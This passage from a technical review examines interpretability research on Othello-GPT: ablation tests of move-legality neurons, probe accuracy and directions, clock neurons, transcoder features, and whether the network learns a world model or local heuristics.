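A second experiment tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns that each flank a single disc, with one pattern along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control, then used their tool to find the neurons matching the target. In 500 games, they set those neurons to zero in positions that contained only one of the two patterns. If the neurons specifically detect the target pattern, zeroing them should lower the move's probability much more in positions with the target than in positions with the control.

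The effects were weaker for the 12 squares bordering the centre, so the researchers also reported results for the other 48 squares separately.

| Effect of ablation | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Average fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Share of cases below 10% of original probability | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
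| Share of cases below 1% of original probability | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern than for the control, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. Singh and colleagues describe it as roughly five- to tenfold, which fits the largest drops in probability on the 48 squares. The average drop is only about twice the control's.

Accuracy is a less useful measure here because a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal move. In one example, ablation cut D1's logit from 8.6 to 4.0, but D1 still counted as a correct prediction because illegal moves scored only about 2.2.

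Removing a group of matching neurons has a larger effect than the 1.5-point average for single neurons in the 2024 survey. The experiments differ in other ways, but a larger effect would be expected if several neurons contribute to the computation for each pattern. Even with the group removed, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of the target cases on the 48 squares.

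Some of this remaining probability may be correct. The researchers excluded positions where the control pattern was also present, but each square has at least 13 other patterns that could make the move legal. If one of them was present, the network should still predict the move after losing the target's neurons. The rest could come from neurons that the trees failed to identify, or from parts of the network that do not follow simple rules. Singh and colleagues concluded that other mechanisms also contribute to the predictions. Restricting the test to positions where the target was the square's only flanking pattern would give a better estimate of their contribution.

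One possible explanation for the fall in the control cases is that some of the removed neurons respond to patterns in more than one direction, so they also help with the control pattern.

### A similar neuron in a smaller network

Both surveys covered the original 8×8 network. The neuron mentioned earlier, from a separately trained 6×6 network, provides a small check on whether other networks learn the same kind of detector. Alfred Wong identifies it as L5N415 in *othello gpt 0* (2025). The 6×6 network has 8 layers, like the original, but only about 6 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its top-ranked move is illegal 0.03% of the time.

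L5N415 raises F2's logit and also pushes the board representation towards an opposing disc on E3 and one of the player's own on D4. With F2 blank, those discs would form another flanking pattern, along a diagonal. But the pattern that activates L5N415 lies along a row, from F2 to F4, and does not require either of those discs.

Wong attributes this side effect to overlapping directions. Boards where F2 is legal often contain the diagonal pattern, and the network's direction for predicting F2 partly overlaps with the directions for the discs in that pattern. A neuron that promotes F2 therefore also writes some information about the board that may be false. Wong suggests this is why probes read the board less accurately after layer 5's MLP in the 6×6 network. Probe accuracy barely falls in the last layers of the 8×8 network, so any similar interference there does little damage to the board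 representation. Wong inferred L5N415's function from its weights and did not ablate it, so its causal role is untested.

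## What board-state features leave unexplained

The directions for predicting moves overlap with the directions for the board in both Wong's 6×6 network and the original Othello-GPT. Nanda once misinterpreted what some neurons in the original were computing because of this overlap. The overlap is one of several reasons to doubt that the board, as probes read it, fully explains how the network chooses legal moves.

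### Whether probes find the directions that neurons read

Nanda took the layer 4 neurons with the most variable activations and compared their output weights with the blank directions. Each neuron seemed to signal that one particular square was blank. Nanda noticed that this made little sense, because a square is blank until someone plays on it, so the network can find the blank squares by looking up the earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues later showed that it does this almost at once. After the first layer's attention heads, before any MLP had run, a probe could tell blank squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

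The neurons' output weights matched the output directions for the same squares even better, with cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9, so the neurons were probably promoting moves rather than computing which squares were blank. Nanda's probe, trained after layer 6, had probably learned to predict that a square was blank from a high score for moving there. He also considered that the network itself might align the blank and output directions.

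A probe can therefore be accurate without exactly matching the directions the neurons read. Nanda thought a probe direction with a cosine of only 0.7 to the true direction might work perfectly well. On its own, such a probe direction would capture 49% of the squared length of an input vector that pointed along the true direction. Such errors could account for some of the input to L5N1393 that lies outside the board directions.

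The decision trees are the best evidence that the probe directions are not badly wrong, because they predict the neurons about as well from those directions as from the true board. Trees that relied on badly wrong directions should have done worse. This evidence covers only the neurons that trees describe well.

A second copy of the board, along other directions, could also explain the missing input. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no such copy, because a retrained probe scored only 33% after they had deleted the original probe's directions. They describe this as random performance, but 33% is worse than a probe should do with no information about the game:

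| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing among the three states at random | 33% |
| Always answering "blank" | about 47% |
| Guessing each square's commonest state at each move | 61.8% |

The 47% follows from the rules, since about 30 of the 64 squares are blank on average over a game. The 61.8% is a baseline from Nanda and colleagues.

The low score may come from how the researchers built or scored the probe. If 33% is the average of separate accuracies for mine, theirs and blank, a probe that always gave the same answer would also score 33%. The probe may also have lacked a constant term, which would make it harder to favour the most common state. Scores near a third can evidently depend on the set-up, since on untrained networks Nanda and colleagues' linear probe scored only 34% to 37%, while Li and colleagues' linear probes were right more than 70% of the time.

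The deletion disabled this probe, but it is weak evidence that the model stores only one copy of the board. A better test would be to retrain the probe with a constant term and score it against the 61.8% baseline. Even then, a linear probe could miss a copy stored in non-linear form.

### Legal moves before the full board

If the network worked strictly in two stages, it would always finish computing the board state before the legal moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the output weights after each layer and looked for the first layer at which the top N moves were exactly the N legal ones.

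From about move 30, halfway through the game, the moves often came before the full board, and this became more common towards the end. Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, since a mistake in a distant corner may not affect any legal move. But the trend remained when only 90% of the squares had to be correct, and when only the squares that make the legal moves playable were counted.

The network may be using shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues suggested that late in the game it could combine blankness with simpler features, such as whether a square is on the edge or surrounded by the player's own discs. Such rules are more likely to produce the full list of legal moves when few squares remain. There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 legal moves from 30 blank squares, but only four ways to choose three from four.

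Rough predictions of legal moves also appear well before layer 5. When Nanda and colleagues applied the output weights directly after layer 0, the top-ranked move was illegal 21.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for an untrained network. When they applied them after layer 4, it was illegal 4.9% of the time.

Yet the board representation determines the final prediction late in the game. In 1,000 cases after move 30, editing it along the probe directions left an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that early layers produce a quick initial prediction that later layers refine using the board. On either account, move-legality neurons may add little in positions where the shortcuts already give the right answer, so removing them there could have a small effect even if they detect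 exactly the patterns researchers think they do.

### The route from the neurons to the output

Researchers often judge move-legality neurons by how strongly they write to a move's logit. An experiment from a bachelor's thesis project suggests that the model can mostly do without this direct route. The researcher replaced the stream entering layer 7's MLP with the sum of the stream after layer 0 and the output of layer 7's attention heads. This deleted everything layers 1 to 6 had written, except what the attention heads had already read.

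On 1,024 games, the share of top-ranked moves that were illegal rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. Predictions of the full set of legal moves worsened more, with the F1 score falling from 0.993 to 0.961.

In this experiment, layer 5 and 6 neurons lost their direct path to the logits, but the network could still predict legal moves. The neurons' output may have reached the logits through layer 7's attention heads, which can read the current token position as well as earlier ones. The heads could also have carried the board state, from which layer 7's MLP could have computed some of the legal moves. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

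Cutting the neurons' direct path does little, but this does not show that the neurons are unnecessary. Setting a layer 5 neuron to zero also changes what the layer 7 heads read, so ablation weakens both the direct and indirect routes and can do serious damage. This also fits Nanda's observation that restoring L5N1393 affected C0 much more than its direct contribution would suggest. Because dropout encourages redundancy, the network may normally use both routes and work with either one alone.

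The same project gave a reason for caution about reading rules from weights. Some neurons in earlier layers seemed to detect when particular discs flip. L1N1411, for example, appeared to respond when a disc placed on H7, G6 or F5 would flip a diagonal line ending at C2. The researcher listed many rules of this kind and matched neurons to them by comparing each neuron's average activation with and without the rule's pattern, then, for each move, kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the rest to their average activations.

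If those neurons caused the flips, the probes should still have shown the right discs changing colour. In most layers, the result was no better than averaging out every neuron. It was better only in later layers, where the experiment left many neurons untouched because they matched some rule. The criterion for matching neurons to rules was loose, and the researcher could not exclude a bug. Even so, the rules had looked convincing in the weights and in two worked examples.

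Keeping only the neurons whose flanking patterns are present, and replacing the activations of the others with their averages, would show whether the rules are enough to predict legal moves. This is a harder test than the one the move-legality neurons have passed, because Singh and colleagues left the poorly described neurons intact.

### Neurons that follow the clock

Some neurons, such as neuron 18 in layer 0, respond to how far the game has progressed, regardless of which moves the players have made. The 2024 survey team called them clock neurons and found evidence that they use the network's encoding of the move number. The team suggested that these neurons help by making some moves more or less likely at different stages. For example, corner and edge moves are impossible at the very start and more likely to be legal later. The team did not test how the network uses this information.

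The number of discs on the board gives the move number, because each move adds one disc to the starting four. A decision tree that checks four squares cannot count the discs, so it would leave a neuron that combined a flanking pattern with the stage of the game partly unexplained, even though the board fully determined the neuron's activation. The stage of the game is one candidate for the missing condition that keeps L5N1393 off in many positions that contain its pattern.

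Zhang added the number of discs to the trees' features and found a similar combination in a 6×6 network. One layer 1 unit was active when the board had at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. In one game, its activation grew from 0.9 at step 27 to 11.0 at step 32.

### Whether single neurons are the right unit

A neuron may carry several unrelated signals or share a signal with other neurons. Zhang therefore replaced each 512-neuron MLP with a transcoder, a substitute with 8,192 units trained so that only a few are active at once. Ideally, each unit, or feature, has a single meaning. The network kept almost all of its accuracy with the transcoders in place.

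Zhang then fitted decision trees to predict when each feature was active. The share of features with near-perfect trees fell steeply with depth:

| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

Zhang's network has only six layers, so its last layer, layer 5, corresponds most closely to layer 7 of the original network. Singh and colleagues also found layer 7 hard to describe with simple rules. Their finding that rule-like neurons cluster in layers 5 and 6 of the original therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's result.

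The two studies also measure different things. Many of Zhang's layer 0 features record simple facts about the moves, such as whether anyone has yet played on a certain square. Their high scores show that the first layer is easy to describe, but they aren't evidence that it detects legal moves. Singh and colleagues counted neurons with an R² above 0.7, a much less strict threshold than an F1 of 0.99.

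The last layer in Zhang's analysis does better than the two before it at the 0.90 threshold. Zhang cautions that most of those fits come from deep trees that are hard to understand. Some of that depth may come from the form of the rule, since a unit that responds to several flanking patterns for one move needs a large tree even if a person could describe the rule in a sentence.

Zhang argues that Singh and colleagues' trees reached an R² of only about 0.8 largely because of neurons with mixed meanings, and that separating the meanings raised the scores above 0.99. The comparison does not support this explanation, because the higher scores are F1 scores, which depend only on whether a unit is on, while R² also depends on how active it is.

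Suppose a neuron is active only when a certain pattern is present, which happens in 10% of positions. Its activation is then 1 half the time and 3 the other half. A tree that identifies the pattern perfectly has an F1 score of 1, but its best prediction when the pattern is present is 2, which gives an R² of only 0.78. A neuron that responds to a single pattern can therefore have an R² close to the supposed ceiling.

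Zhang's trees also had up to ten levels and about 700 features to choose from, compared with four levels and 320 features in the earlier study. The 2024 team had already found 610 ordinary neurons with F1 scores above 0.99 without separating any mixed meanings. Mixed meanings may still limit the fits for other neurons. Fitting the same trees to the ordinary neurons and the transcoder features of one network, with the same score for both, could show how much.

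In Zhang's own analysis, a single tree was enough for more than 70% of the features, but 13% to 20% seemed to depend on properties missing from the list. Better descriptions of the game might therefore explain more than better units would.

### Legality of the move just played

The probes that Cao and colleagues trained after layer 5 classify whether a move the network has already received is legal. They took a game up to some move, then either kept the real move or substituted an illegal one, and trained a probe on the residual stream at the position of that move to distinguish the two cases. The probes are therefore not direct evidence that the network has a list of legal next moves by that point.

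The probe was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also had to identify the broken rule, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These results show that an illegal move leaves a recognisable trace. The trace could come from the network comparing the move with its earlier predictions, or from a failed board update, such as a new disc that flips nothing. Cao and colleagues did not test what causes the trace or whether the network uses it. Their probes therefore provide little evidence about move-legality neurons, which concern squares where the next player might move.

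The network's own output weights give better evidence about those squares. When Nanda and colleagues applied these weights after layer 5, the top-ranked next move was illegal only 1.5% of the time. Much of the information about the next move is therefore already in linear form at that point, regardless of what the probes for past moves detect.

### World model or local heuristics

Researchers disagree about what these results imply about the network as a whole. The 2024 team's best guess was that Othello-GPT has learned many independent heuristics, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it had also learned a more compact algorithm.

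Much of their evidence concerns how the network computes the board. Neuron L1N421, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule does not apply to other parts of the board. It also does not depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the errors.

A commenter on the team's write-up doubted that a transformer of this size could do anything much more systematic. A person can update the board after each move, but the network finishes computing each board in too late a layer to use it in computing the next. Even a general rule for flanking would have to run separately for every square, which might take as much machinery as separate detectors.

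Others emphasise the board representation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that their representations were highly similar after alignment. They took this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. Zhang cites them in support of local heuristics, but they conclude the opposite. The similarity does not rule out local heuristics, however, since different models could also learn similar ones. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and attributes a systematic understanding of the game to Othello-GPT, based on the probes and board edits.

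Some of the disagreement comes from the term "world model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a testable definition. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its internal state to the state of the world. It uses the model if its output depends on that state. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can recover it from the input. The definition allows the model to be approximate and does not require the network to compute it elegantly.

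Othello-GPT comes close to meeting these conditions. Garg proposes scoring a probe by how much of the gap it closes between the accuracy possible from simple inputs and the accuracy possible from the full input. The full list of moves determines the board, so the maximum accuracy here is 100%. The mine/theirs probe closes about 93% of the gap between the baseline that ignores flips and this maximum. The board edits provide the causal evidence.

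One prominent criticism of Othello-GPT applies to a version trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues report that when Vafa and colleagues tested this version, it could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games, which contains the neurons discussed here, did not show this inconsistency.

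Move-legality neurons use the board representation, as a world model requires, but each one depends on only a few fixed squares, as a local heuristic would. Since the rule for legal moves is itself a list of local patterns, a complete set of accurate detectors would implement the rule exactly and still look like a collection of heuristics. Unlike these detectors, L1N421 follows a rule that is only approximately right, and it belongs to the earlier stage, where the network computes the board state from the moves.
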